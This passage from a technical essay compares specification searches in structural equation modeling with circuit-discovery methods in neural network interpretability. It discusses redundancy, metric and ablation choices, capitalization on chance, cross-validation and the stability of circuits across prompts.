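ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged. Suppose the two edges into this unit carry x = 1 and y = 1 on the original prompt, and both carry 0 on the corrupted one. On the original prompt, the intact network outputs 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1.

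Removing only the first edge sets x = 0, and the output is 1 − ReLU(0), which is still 1. Removing only the second edge gives the same result. Removing both makes the output 1 − ReLU(1) = 0. Each edge therefore has zero effect when removed alone, even though the two together produce the entire behaviour.

The methods handle this differently:

- **Exact patching, one edge at a time,** gives both edges a score of 0. A researcher who drops every edge with a low score loses the behaviour.
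- **EAP** also gives both a score of 0, because the output is flat around x = y = 1.
- **ACDC** removes whichever edge it tests first, at no cost. Removing the other would now change the output from 1 to 0, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit works, but the order of testing has decided which edge is in it.
- **EAP-IG** with five steps takes slopes at x = y = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The slope is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so each edge gets a score of 0.4 in absolute value, and both rank as important.
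- **A learned mask** makes the output equal to z₁ + z₂, up to a maximum of 1. The penalty on edges favours reaching 1 as cheaply as possible, and a single edge is enough for that.

Conmy and colleagues built such a unit into a one-layer transformer and ran three methods on it. ACDC found one of the two inputs. A mask-based method also found one, along with several irrelevant nodes. A method that scores components by their gradients found neither input.

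If the search starts instead from the empty graph, with both edges removed, the output is 0. Adding either edge raises the output to 1, so each has an effect of 1, but adding both also raises it only to 1. The indices for the two repairs to the sleep model overlapped in the same way. Scoring redundant changes one at a time overstates their effect in a search that adds edges and understates it in a search that removes them.

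The reverse happens when a unit needs both inputs, as in output = ReLU(x + y − 1).

| Effect on the output | Removing one edge from the full graph | Adding one edge to the empty graph | Removing or adding both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either input is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both inputs are needed | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Neither direction is reliable on its own, but an edge that matters in either of these units has a large effect in at least one direction. Measuring each edge's effect separately in both directions takes little compute and finds these edges, although it can miss edges in larger groups, such as a group of three where any two are enough.

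Real networks contain alternative routes. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that pruning therefore keeps some individually dispensable edges and removes others, and that small differences in the prompts can change which ones remain. An edge's absence from a pruned circuit is thus weak evidence that the network does not use it. This is a serious defect if the researcher claims that the omitted edges play no part, which is what a missing arrow means in a path diagram.

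### Choices that change the result

Before the search starts, a researcher has to choose the prompts, the output measure, the replacement for removed activations, and either a threshold or a circuit size. All of these choices can affect which circuit the search finds and how faithful that circuit appears.

A lower threshold keeps more edges, so the circuit depends on the threshold chosen. On the Python documentation task, ACDC at a threshold of 0.095 left out a head that earlier researchers had described as supporting but not essential. At 0.005, it produced a circuit of 258 edges that included the head. Averaging over circuit sizes, as the MIB benchmark does, compares methods fairly, but someone who wants to explain a behaviour still has to choose one circuit.

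**Output measure.** GPT-2 small has some heads that work against the right answer in the Mary-and-John task. Removing one raises the logit difference, so a search that only avoids lowering the logit difference removes it. KL divergence measures change from the full network's output in either direction, but even with it ACDC recovered these heads only at very small thresholds. Conmy and colleagues also scored ACDC's edges against the published circuit for this task, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ACDC scored 0.87 with KL divergence and 0.59 with the logit difference.

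To test an edge, a researcher can replace the activation it carries with zero, with its average over many prompts, or with its value on one other prompt (resampling). *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains why this choice affects which edges count as necessary. It examines a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes what share of the characters so far are an "x". One edge carries only the position of each character. Position is the same in every prompt, so resampling doesn't remove it and the edge looks unnecessary. Replacing the activation with zero does remove it, and the edge becomes essential. ACDC and two other methods had seemed to fail on this model because the reference circuit was based on replacement with zeros, while the searches used resampling. When Miller and colleagues used a reference circuit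 based on resampling, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

Bhaskar and colleagues note that earlier work generally tested circuits on the same prompts used to find them. To avoid overfitting, they split their prompts into separate sets for discovery, tuning and testing.

Miller and colleagues also measured how much faithfulness changes when the circuit stays the same but the test varies. They used the circuit published by Wang and colleagues, which had kept 87% of the logit difference. Replacing individual edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Using resampled activations instead of averages lowered it, as did replacing activations at every word position instead of only those that the circuit leaves out. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%, which means that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one.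 The variant closest to the original hypothesis, with specific edges at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%. Bayat Makou and colleagues likewise find much higher accuracy when a test keeps every edge leaving a circuit's nodes instead of only the edges that the search selected.

A circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged across prompts before or after dividing by the full network's. Suppose the full network has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 200%)/2, or 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that the other order gave substantially higher scores for the same circuit. On single prompts the percentage sometimes ran into the tens of thousands. Wu and colleagues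 attribute such extremes mainly to the score's definition, since dividing by a very small logit difference can give any circuit a very bad score.

These shifts can also change which of two circuits scores higher. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equally large circuits from the same search method. They called one circuit better if it agreed more often with the full network on new prompts, and tested whether faithfulness, measured by KL divergence, ranked the pair the same way. On the four tasks in pretrained models, faithfulness ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. The overall rate was similar across output measures, at 18.0% with KL divergence, 16.4% with the logit difference and 17.6% with a difference in probabilities. It varied much more with the replacement values, from 18.0% with resampling to 27.6% with averages and 41.2% with zeros.

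Part of that last contrast comes from the design, because Geng and colleagues used resampling to decide which circuit was better. Wrong choices under resampling also lost only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points of agreement on average, measured on 100 prompts. But the errors were not all noise. Geng and colleagues took 100 wrongly ranked pairs whose errors persisted on new prompts, and restored some of the original activations outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a set of restorations within 50 attempts that corrected the ranking on both the old and the new prompts. The replacement values had evidently disturbed the parts of the network under test, some circuits more than others.

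### Reporting the size of each effect

The expected parameter change makes up for the modification index's sensitivity to sample size. Circuit searches do not quite share this problem. ACDC's threshold applies to an average over prompts, which does not grow as the researcher adds prompts, so the threshold is already a cutoff on effect size.

The threshold does not account for sampling error. Suppose that removing an edge raises the divergence by 0.06 on average over 100 prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.3. With τ at 0.05, the edge is kept, but the standard error is 0.03, so another hundred prompts could easily reverse the decision. Readers cannot tell this from a published list of edges, but they could if the list included each edge's score and standard error.

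Hanna and colleagues call for published circuits to include edge scores because researchers often compare two circuits by counting the components they share, which treats important and marginal edges alike. Scores would show whether the shared edges are the important ones. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for naming a thing's category and the circuit for naming a country's capital had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task.

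The scores need a common scale and a sign to be useful. A threshold of 0.05 has a different meaning for a KL divergence than for a logit difference, much as the size of a raw expected parameter change depends on its units. Dividing each score by the difference in the metric between the full network and one with every edge removed gives a share of the behaviour, which readers can compare across tasks. The sign distinguishes edges that support the behaviour from those that oppose it.

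However, effect sizes do not solve the problem of redundancy. An edge's score depends on which other edges are present, just as an expected parameter change depends on the rest of the model. In the example with two redundant edges, the edge that ACDC keeps has an effect of 0 in the full network and 1 in the finished circuit. Both numbers are correct, and a reader needs both to know that the network has another route.

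## What happened when modified structural models met new data

Modification indices and edge scores both rank changes by their effect as measured on the data at hand. Part of the misfit in any sample is due to chance in who was sampled, and a search will correct for that part as readily as for real faults in the model. This is called capitalization on chance. A researcher with a single sample cannot detect it, because the modified model does fit that sample better. Detecting it requires running the same search on another sample or testing the modified model on people whose data did not shape it.

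### Thirty parameters that are truly zero

Suppose a correct model fixes 30 parameters at zero. Each parameter's modification index exceeds the cutoff of 3.84 by chance in 5% of samples. If the 30 tests are independent, no index exceeds the cutoff in 0.95³⁰, or 21%, of samples. In the other 79%, at least one parameter appears to need freeing.

A search frees the parameter with the largest modification index. The largest of 30 chance values is much bigger than a typical one, and half the time it exceeds 5.2. For two standardised variables and n = 200, an index of 5.2 corresponds to a sample correlation of 0.16, even though the true correlation is zero. The rule that combines the index with power would still class this parameter as misspecified.

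Longer lists of candidates make this worse. With 69 independent candidates, the largest index exceeds 6.6 by chance half the time, and with 178 it exceeds 8.3 just as often. A stricter cutoff for each test would help, but it would also make the search miss more real faults. *A Monte Carlo Investigation of Methods for Controlling Type I Errors* (Green, Thompson and Babyak, 1998) compares ways of setting the cutoff.

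Indices in a real model are not independent. The two fixed parameters in the sleep model always have the same index, so the chance that at least one of them is falsely significant is 5%, not the 9.75% expected from two independent tests. The 79% figure is therefore an illustration, and measuring how much chance matters in practice requires repeated samples.

### The same search on sample after sample

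MacCallum, Roznowski and Necowitz (1992), in *Model Modifications in Covariance Structure Analysis*, drew repeated samples from two large data sets. Green and Thompson (2010), in *Can Specification Searches Be Useful for Hypothesis Generation?*, describe one of these studies in detail. Its data came from a questionnaire completed by 3,694 employees of two hospitals. The model had 21 measured variables and seven latent ones, including satisfaction with pay and thoughts of leaving.

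MacCallum and colleagues first ran the search on all 3,694 employees as a standard of comparison. Its first four changes each let a questionnaire item load on a second latent variable. The researchers then drew ten samples at each of eight sizes and used the search to make four changes in each sample.

| Sample size | Searches, out of ten, that made the same four changes as the full data | Average share of a search's changes that were among those four |
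|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 30% |
| 150 | None | 38% |
| 200 | None | 40% |
| 250 | None | 55% |
| 325 | One | 60% |
| 400 | Two | 65% |
| 800 | Four | 68% |
| 1,200 | Six | 82% |

None of the 40 searches on samples of 250 or fewer arrived at the same four changes. Yet every change in the study was significant at the 1% level or better, so each would have looked well supported to a researcher with only one of these samples. The right-hand column, which Green and Thompson calculated from the published lists of changes, shows more agreement. At 250 people, the full data also supported a little over half the changes.

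Ten samples per size give only rough percentages. If six of the ten succeed, the true rate could be anywhere between about 26% and 88%. Green and Thompson therefore obtained the original covariance table, treated it as the population and generated 1,000 samples at each of four sizes. They also varied the list of parameters that the search could free, using a long list of 178 that included many error covariances and a short list of 69 that left them out.

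| | N = 200 | N = 500 | N = 800 | N = 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 candidates: all four changes match | 17% | 46% | 67% | 78% |
| 69 candidates: average share that match | 65% | 82% | 90% | 94% |
| 178 candidates: all four changes match | 6% | 21% | 32% | 39% |
| 178 candidates: average share that match | 52% | 70% | 77% | 81% |

With 1,200 people, dropping the error covariances from the list doubled the rate of complete agreement. A researcher can do this before seeing any data, and only has to decide which parameters would be interpretable.

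The two rows for each list are related. Raising 0.94 to the fourth power gives 0.78, and the same calculation reproduces every other figure for the short list to within about a percentage point. Complete agreement is about as frequent as it would be if the four matches were independent. By the same reasoning, a search with thirteen steps, each 94% reliable, would agree completely less than half the time. Another sample would therefore probably not reproduce a long series of modifications in full, even if most of the individual changes are sound.

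Green and Thompson are more hopeful than their predecessors because they need the search only to suggest hypotheses for later testing. For that purpose, not all four changes have to be right, and the search can continue past the fourth. After eight steps with the short list, searches had found on average 82% of the population's first four changes in samples of 200, and 94% in samples of 500. Picking eight of the 69 candidates at random would find 12%. Green and Thompson advise keeping the list short, using large samples, searching deeper than the final model requires, and reporting the starting model and the list along with the result.

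This advice is reasonable, but if a search makes eight changes, at least four of them are not among the population's first four, so the researcher gets good candidates mixed with at least as many that are more doubtful. A match also means only that the same search makes that change on the whole population, and the change may still be wrong. Nobody knows the true model for the hospital employees, and two standard versions of the search partly disagreed even on the population table. They chose the same first four changes in a different order, but the eighth change made by the version with the short list was not among the first fifteen made by the other.

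### Searches that fail without sampling error

A modification index can point to the wrong parameter in a sample of any size, because it assumes that the rest of the model is right. Green and Thompson distinguish these errors of misspecification from errors of sampling. To study misspecification errors, researchers have to know the true model, so they have to simulate the data from a model they specify themselves.

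The early work on this question is MacCallum's 1986 study and a 1988 sequel by Silvia and MacCallum. According to Green and Thompson's summary of these and the 1992 study, a search is more likely to succeed if the initial model is already close to the truth, the list of candidates has many relevant parameters and few irrelevant ones, and the sample is large. Samples below 200 were not enough. Cribbie, citing the 1986 and 1992 studies, adds that the probability of a wrong decision is related to the number of modifications.

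*Simulation Studies of the Reliability of Computer-Aided Model Specification* (Spirtes, Scheines and Glymour, 1990) was the largest comparison of programs, and it started an argument. The researchers generated 360 data sets from nine models with latent variables, half of them with 200 simulated people and half with 2,000. They deleted one or more connections from each model and tested whether three programs could restore them. LISREL VI and EQS freed parameters one at a time, using modification indices. The third program was the researchers' own TETRAD II.

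TETRAD II checks equalities between products of correlations. If four variables have one common cause and no other connection, then r₁₂·r₃₄ = r₁₃·r₂₄, whatever the strengths of the arrows. Other graphs imply other equalities, or none. The program scores a graph by whether the equalities that graph implies hold in the data. It also follows several branches of the search and returns every graph that ties for the best score.

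| Program | Success, N = 200 | Success, N = 2,000 | Models returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| TETRAD II | 52.2% | 95% | Usually two or three, sometimes about eleven |
| LISREL VI | 15.0% | 18.8% | One |
| EQS | 10.0% | 13.3% | One |

A program succeeded if its output included exactly the true model, which favours a program that returns several models. *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, gives a fuller account of the same work and allows for this by supposing that a user picks one model at random from TETRAD II's list. TETRAD II's success rate is then 42.3% in the large samples and 30.2% in the small ones, still about twice LISREL's.

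When the sample grew tenfold, sampling error shrank by about two thirds but LISREL's success rate barely changed, so sampling error cannot be the main reason for its failures. One cause was that several parameters often had the same or nearly the same index, and LISREL and EQS freed whichever came first in an arbitrary order. On one of the nine models, LISREL succeeded in three of 20 large samples. Spirtes and colleagues calculate that it would have succeeded in 16 if it had followed up every tied parameter.

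Jöreskog and Sörbom, who developed LISREL, objected to the scoring. *Model Search With TETRAD II and LISREL* (1990) argues that some of LISREL's supposed errors were equivalent models, which no covariance data could tell apart from the true one. They repeated the experiment on the eighth model and report that LISREL performs very well once all equivalent models count as correct. Details in the book support them on this model, since TETRAD II returned about twelve versions of it and four of those tied for the best chi-square probability. A program that has to name one of four tied models will name the true one about a quarter of the time, however well it searches.

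Bentler and Chou (1990), in *Model Search With TETRAD II and EQS*, make a similar point about three of the nine models. They add that nobody recommends the blind forward search that the study ran in EQS. This is a fair defence of the program but a weaker description of what researchers do, since those in the studies Cribbie counted rarely rejected a change on theoretical grounds.

Equivalence does not explain all the errors either. On the fourth model, LISREL missed the right answer in nine of 20 large samples for reasons unrelated to ties, while TETRAD II missed it in two. On the fifth, LISREL failed every time, partly because its estimation broke down.

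In samples of 200, TETRAD II was right 75.7% of the time when its list included LISREL's model and 46.9% when it did not. In samples of 2,000, LISREL was never right when the two programs disagreed. Agreement between searches that work on different principles is therefore some evidence for a model, and disagreement is a strong reason to doubt it.

Searches do worse still in more complicated designs. The dissertation *Specification searches in multilevel structural equation modeling* simulated data in which people belong to clusters, such as pupils in schools. Researchers usually have a theory about individuals but none about clusters, so they must search for the cluster-level model. The simulation varied the starting model, the search method, the correction for multiple tests, the number and size of the clusters, and how alike the members of a cluster were. At the largest sample size, the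 best combination recovered the true cluster-level model in under 20% of attempts. Most of the others did so in under 5%, and some never did. The best combination started with every parameter free and removed the unnecessary ones, without correcting for multiple tests. This suggests the searches missed real parameters at least as often as they added false ones.

### Testing the modified model on a second sample

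The obvious safeguard is to fit the model to data from some people and test it on data from others. Cudeck and Browne turned this into a procedure in 1983.

1. Divide the sample at random into a calibration half and a validation half.
2. Fit each candidate model to the calibration half, and do any searching there too. Keep the table of variances and covariances that the fitted model implies.
3. Without estimating anything again, compute the discrepancy F between that table and the one observed in the validation half.
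4. Prefer the model with the smallest discrepancy. If there is no searching, the two halves can then swap roles as a check.

The sleep model shows how this can go either way. In a calibration sample, sleep and score correlate at 0.45. The original model implies a correlation of 0.30, and the model with the direct arrow implies 0.45. Suppose that, of the three correlations, only the one between sleep and score differs in the validation sample.

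| Correlation of sleep and score in the validation sample | Discrepancy, original model | Discrepancy, with the direct arrow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.023 |
| 0.42 | 0.030 | 0.002 |

The added arrow stays in the model if the new correlation is above about 0.38, roughly halfway between the two models' predictions. The model with the arrow could not have fit the calibration sample worse than the original did, but it can fit the validation sample worse.

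Validation results also have sampling error. If the direct arrow is real and exactly as strong as estimated, the model without it will still do better in a validation sample of 201 people about 6% of the time. With 51 people, that rises to 22%. Splitting 201 people into two halves gives 13% and leaves less data for the search. MacCallum and colleagues found that cross-validation results could vary erratically between samples, and some of that variation is unavoidable with samples of the size psychologists usually have. In their study, the models being validated also differed between samples because each came from its own search. They recommend that researchers state alternative models in advance instead.

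A validation sample protects against chance results only if nobody uses it to choose a model. A researcher who tries ten modified models on it and reports the best has done a second search, and needs a third sample to test the result.

Paul Meehl and Niels Waller proposed testing a model by holding back correlations instead of people. Their procedure estimates the model's parameters from just enough of the correlations, then uses them to predict the rest. MacCallum, Browne and Preacher, in *Comments on the Meehl–Waller (2002) Procedure for Appraisal of Path Analysis Models*, agree that a model has to account for data not used to estimate it, but show that the result can depend heavily on which correlations the researcher holds back. In one example, a model with four parameters had to reproduce five correlations. Holding back one correlation gave an error of 0.10, which beat a rival model's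 0.32. Holding back another, equally legitimate correlation gave an error of 0.34. Both tests also depended on just one of the model's four parameters, so neither tested the other three.

### Estimating the result from one sample

Many researchers cannot spare half their sample. In 1989 Browne and Cudeck published an index that estimates, from a single sample, how well a fitted model would do on a new sample of the same size:

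single-sample index = F + 2q/(N − 1)

where F is the minimum misfit, q is the number of free parameters and N is the number of people. Lower is better.

Two uncorrelated variables show where the 2 comes from. Freeing their correlation lowers the misfit in the original sample by r², where r is the sample correlation. On average r² is 1/n, where n is N − 1. On a new sample, predicting a correlation of r instead of zero raises the misfit by r², again 1/n on average. The original sample therefore understates the misfit on new data by 2/n for this one parameter, and by about 2q/n for q of them.

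The hospital data allow a comparison at a realistic scale. The 21 variables have 231 variances and covariances, and q is 231 minus the degrees of freedom. The chi-squares are those Green and Thompson report for all 3,694 employees as the search with the short list proceeds.

| Changes made | Chi-square | q | F | 2q/(N − 1) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,215.44 | 54 | 0.871 | 0.029 | 0.900 |
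| 4 | 1,825.06 | 58 | 0.494 | 0.031 | 0.526 |
| 8 | 1,396.68 | 62 | 0.378 | 0.034 | 0.412 |
| 12 | 1,177.21 | 66 | 0.319 | 0.036 | 0.355 |

The model with twelve changes scores far better on the index. Multiplying the formula by N − 1 shows that a change improves the index if it lowers chi-square by more than 2 per parameter. The last four changes had to lower chi-square by more than 8 to improve the index, and they lowered it by 219.

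In small samples, the penalty is more likely to determine which model the index favours. For the sleep model with 201 people, the index is 0.048 + 0.050 = 0.098 for the original model and 0 + 0.060 = 0.060 with the direct arrow. With 51 people, the values are 0.248 and 0.240, so the index still favours adding the arrow, although the chi-square test did not reject the original model at that sample size. With 41 people, they are 0.298 and 0.300, so the index favours the original model.

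The derivation assumes that the researcher chose the parameter before looking at the data. A search instead frees the parameter with the largest modification index, so the average value of r² no longer applies. For 30 parameters that are all truly zero, the largest index exceeds 5.2 half the time. The fit in the original sample is then overstated by at least 2 × 5.2/n, but the penalty is still 2/n. The single-sample index would wrongly favour freeing one of the 30 in 16% of samples if the researcher had named it in advance, and in 99% if a search picked it.

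The formula includes q, the number of parameters in the final model, but not the number of other parameters the search considered. Two researchers who report the same model therefore get the same index, even if one specified it beforehand and the other found it among 178 candidates. The two-sample procedure avoids this problem because a parameter that fits only chance features of the calibration half does badly in the validation half, however it was found.

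A heavier penalty reduces the problem but does not remove it. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds ln N to chi-square for each free parameter, so with 200 people a new parameter has to lower chi-square by more than 5.3 to improve BIC. The largest of 30 modification indices that reflect only chance still exceeds 5.3 in 48% of samples.

### Estimates and intervals after a search

The same selection inflates the estimates reported for the freed parameters. With n = 200 and a true correlation of 0.10, the estimated correlation averages 0.18 across the samples in which it reaches significance.

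The search distorts confidence intervals more. A 95% interval contains the true value in 95% of samples if the researcher would have reported it whatever the result. But if a search frees a parameter only when its modification index exceeds 3.84, the interval for a freed parameter almost always excludes zero. When the parameter's true value is zero, almost every reported interval is therefore wrong.

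Inference after selection is the branch of statistics that deals with this. One approach is to compare a result only with others that would have passed the selection. An index of 5.2 has an ordinary p-value of 0.023, but only 5% of truly zero parameters pass the cutoff. Of those that pass, about 45% (0.023 divided by 0.05) have an index at least that large, so the adjusted p-value is about 0.45. This correction is easy because the selection rule is a single cutoff. It is much harder to say which samples would have led to the same model when a search has several rounds, each depending on the last, and the researcher sometimes overrules the program on theoretical grounds. Estimating the parameters again in a new sample avoids this difficulty.

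### Comparing models chosen in advance

Stating the rival models beforehand, as MacCallum and colleagues recommend, removes the search but doesn't make the choice between them stable. In *The Problem of Model Selection Uncertainty in Structural Equation Modeling*, Preacher and Merkle simulated nine variables from a known model and used BIC to compare three other models. They drew 1,000 samples at each of six sizes from 80 to 5,000.

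In samples of 500, model A had the lowest BIC about 72% of the time, model B about 24%, and model C in the rest. The margins were often large. A difference of more than 6 is conventionally considered strong evidence, and model B won by that much in about 14% of the samples, even though A had the lower BIC on average at this sample size. In one illustration, B came first in one sample of 500 and last in the next, both times by more than 6.

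Larger samples did not steadily reduce the uncertainty about which model BIC would select. BIC favours simple models in small samples and better-fitting ones in large samples, so its expected choice changed from A to B somewhere between 500 and 1,500 people. Near such a crossover, the two models are about equally likely to be selected, whatever the sample size.

Preacher and Merkle also tested whether researchers can use a single sample to estimate how unstable its model ranking is. They used the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the original one with replacement. It gave good confidence intervals for a model's BIC and for the difference in BIC between two models. But it did not reliably estimate how often each ranking would occur in fresh samples, because the resamples share the original sample's peculiarities. These estimates were best when the models were so far apart that the ranking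 was hardly in doubt. An interval for the difference in BIC is therefore more useful to report than the ranking frequencies, and if it includes zero, the researcher can't conclude that either model is better.

Ranking three fixed models is much easier than running a search that compares dozens of candidates in each round. If the ranking can change this much between samples of 500, such a search has little chance of being more stable.

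### Searching more thoroughly by computer

Recent work on automated search addresses a different weakness. Freeing one parameter at a time can take the search in the wrong direction. *Specification Search as a Combinatorial Optimization Problem* (Siemund, 2023) represents a model as a list of ones and zeros, with one digit for each parameter that could be free. A questionnaire with 15 items and three latent variables has 48 such parameters if error covariances are left aside, which gives about 280 trillion possible models. No program can fit them all, so the search needs a method for choosing which ones to try.

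Tabu search moves to the best neighbouring model and cannot reverse its recent moves, which lets it leave a model that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of models and combines the better ones. Ant colony optimisation builds new models at random, giving more weight to parameters that appeared in earlier good models.

Siemund reviews earlier tests of these methods, some with success rates far above those of 1990. In a 2014 study by Marcoulides and Leite, tabu search found the correct model in every run. Ant colony optimisation found exactly the correct model in at most half of its runs and tended to add too many parameters. A genetic algorithm that Murohashi and Toyoda tested in 2007 succeeded in 36% to 96% of runs, depending on its settings and how complex the true model was. In Siemund's own simulations, which varied the sample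 size and the starting model, a simple genetic algorithm did best overall. Tabu search did better under some of the more complex conditions, and combinations of methods did best under the most complex ones.

Both of the earlier studies used samples of 1,000, which Siemund regards as favourable for the social sciences. The programs could also reach the true model, and most of the models were simple, with each item loading on a single latent variable. The perfect score for tabu search shows that a one-step-at-a-time search can be improved considerably when the data are plentiful and clean.

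Automated search works less well with a sample of 200 people. A method that explores more models is better at finding the one with the best score, but the score partly reflects chance features of the sample, and a larger set of models is more likely to include one that happens to fit those features. Marcoulides and Leite scored their models by chi-square, by BIC and by a combination of fit indices, all computed on the same data used for the search. A model found this way needs to be tested on a second sample as much as one found by hand.

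## How circuits hold up on new samples and wordings

MacCallum and colleagues tested specification search by repeating it on many samples of hospital employees. Interpretability researchers can repeat a circuit search on new prompts much more easily. The search may select different edges on the new prompts, and the edges it selected earlier may no longer reproduce the network's behaviour. Either failure can occur without the other, because two circuits may share few edges and both work, and a search may return the same poor circuit every time.

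### The same search on resampled prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) repeated the search with EAP-IG on three tasks: the Mary-and-John sentences, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and completing a date range with a later year. The networks were GPT-2 small, the billion-parameter Llama-3.2-1B, and a version of Llama trained further to follow instructions.

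They varied the prompts by drawing 100 bootstrap samples with replacement from one set, generating new datasets of the same kind, and paraphrasing the prompts. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges found in both circuits divided by the number found in either. Two circuits of ten edges that share eight have a Jaccard index of 8/12, or 0.67. Green and Thompson's measure for the hospital data would give the same pair 80%, so the two scales are not directly comparable.

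| Average overlap between circuits | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Mary-and-John, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Mary-and-John, Llama with instruction training | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Later year, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Later year, Llama with instruction training | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
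| Verb agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Verb agreement, Llama with instruction training | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |

On the five rows with all three tests, the overlap averages 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. Méloux and colleagues suggest from this that sampling noise changes individual edges more than rewording does, but that inference is doubtful. Two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size, because both reflect the same sampling error. On the Mary-and-John task in Llama, circuits from bootstrap samples also disagreed with the full network on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. Resampling alone should not quadruple the average disagreement, so the two conditions probably differed in something else, such as the size or make-up of the datasets. The low overlaps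 within the bootstrap column are firmer evidence than the differences between columns.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Only verb agreement in GPT-2 small meets this threshold, and EAP-IG's circuit for that task had a single edge. Overlap is a coarse measure for very small circuits. Two one-edge circuits can only have an overlap of 0 or 1, and two seven-edge circuits that differ in one edge have an overlap of 6/8, or 0.75, which is below the threshold. An overlap is therefore hard to interpret without the number of edges.

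Overlap also has to be reported with a measure of fit, because a fairly reproducible search can still produce poor circuits. Verb-agreement circuits in Llama had an overlap of 0.80 across new datasets, yet they disagreed with the full network on 77% of prompts.

### Why the selected edges change

Part of the variation comes from the network. When Méloux and colleagues patched edges exactly, one prompt at a time, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean effect. When they used EAP's estimates instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

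Averaging over many prompts makes each edge's score more precise, but a search also needs a cutoff between the edges it keeps and the edges it drops. Suppose only one of two edges can take the last place in a circuit. Their true average scores are 1.00 and 0.95, and each score has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts. If the scores vary independently, the weaker edge takes the place in 36% of samples of 100 prompts, 13% of samples of 1,000, and about one in 5,000 samples of 10,000. Researchers who generate their prompts can routinely make a sample a hundred times larger, which psychologists can rarely do.

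Swaps of this kind matter little to the circuit's behaviour because the two edges are almost equally important, but the Jaccard index counts them like the loss of a main edge. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that circuits could have a stable core and a changing periphery, and one of their results suggests this. They varied the data and the search settings together and found 330 circuits for the later-year task in GPT-2 small. Of the network's 32,491 edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, 94 in at least 30% of them, and seven in more than 80%.

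In *CircuitSteer* (2026), the circuits changed between two samples of prompts, but this made little practical difference. The paper uses circuits in the language model Gemma-2-2B to build steering vectors, which researchers add to a network's activations to change its behaviour. Across the two samples, the circuits had edge overlaps of 0.77 for one behaviour and 0.58 for another. The resulting vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction, and they changed the behaviour by nearly the same amount. Averaging over the features in the circuit had removed most of the effect of individual edges, but this doesn't help a researcher who wants to explain what each edge does.

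A better estimator can reduce the variation without more prompts. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by its average slope, as if the activation changed evenly along the way from the corrupted input to the original. CEAP, the successor that Wu and colleagues propose, multiplies each slope by the change that occurs in that step:

CEAP score = slope₁ × change₁ + … + slopeₘ × changeₘ

In an example adapted from their proof, one edge's activation rises by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3, while the output's slope is 1, then 0, then 1. The edge's real contribution is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3, or 0.67. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise by the average slope and gets 5/3 × 2/3, or 1.11, because it counts movement that occurred where the output was flat. A second edge rises by 1 in each step with a constant slope of 1/3, and both methods correctly give it 1.00. EAP-IG therefore wrongly ranks the first edge above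 the second, while CEAP ranks them correctly.

To test stability, Wu and colleagues took about 10,000 prompts per task, drew four subsamples of 1,000 without replacement, and compared the circuits from all six pairs of subsamples. They did this separately for each template in four networks of up to 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP's circuits overlapped as much as or more than EAP-IG's, but were not consistently more faithful. The proof concerns ranking when the output is a sum of separate branches. It does not directly address variation between samples, so the better ranking is a plausible but unproven explanation of the extra stability.

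Researchers can also remove unreliable edges before they build the circuit. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes a filter that recomputes the edge scores on bootstrap samples and discards edges whose scores have an unstable sign. These edges support the behaviour in some samples and oppose it in others, so they are poor candidates for an explanation.

### Circuits for different templates

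None of these remedies helps if the network processes prompts differently depending on their wording. To look for such differences, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts written from many templates. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. Noise in the search would have lowered the overlap within groups too, so it cannot be the main cause of this pattern.

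In one test, a circuit found on one prompt favoured the wrong verb form on another. For the fragment "The teachers the parent", the full network gave the right verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong one. The prompt's own circuit gave a lead of 0.07, while a circuit found on "The senators like to watch television shows and" gave −0.22. Swapping circuits in the opposite direction did less damage, reducing the lead from 0.35 to 0.26. The circuits had 712 and 754 edges and shared about 164. However, this is a single pair of prompts, and they differ in more than their template, since one calls for a plural verb and the other for a singular one.

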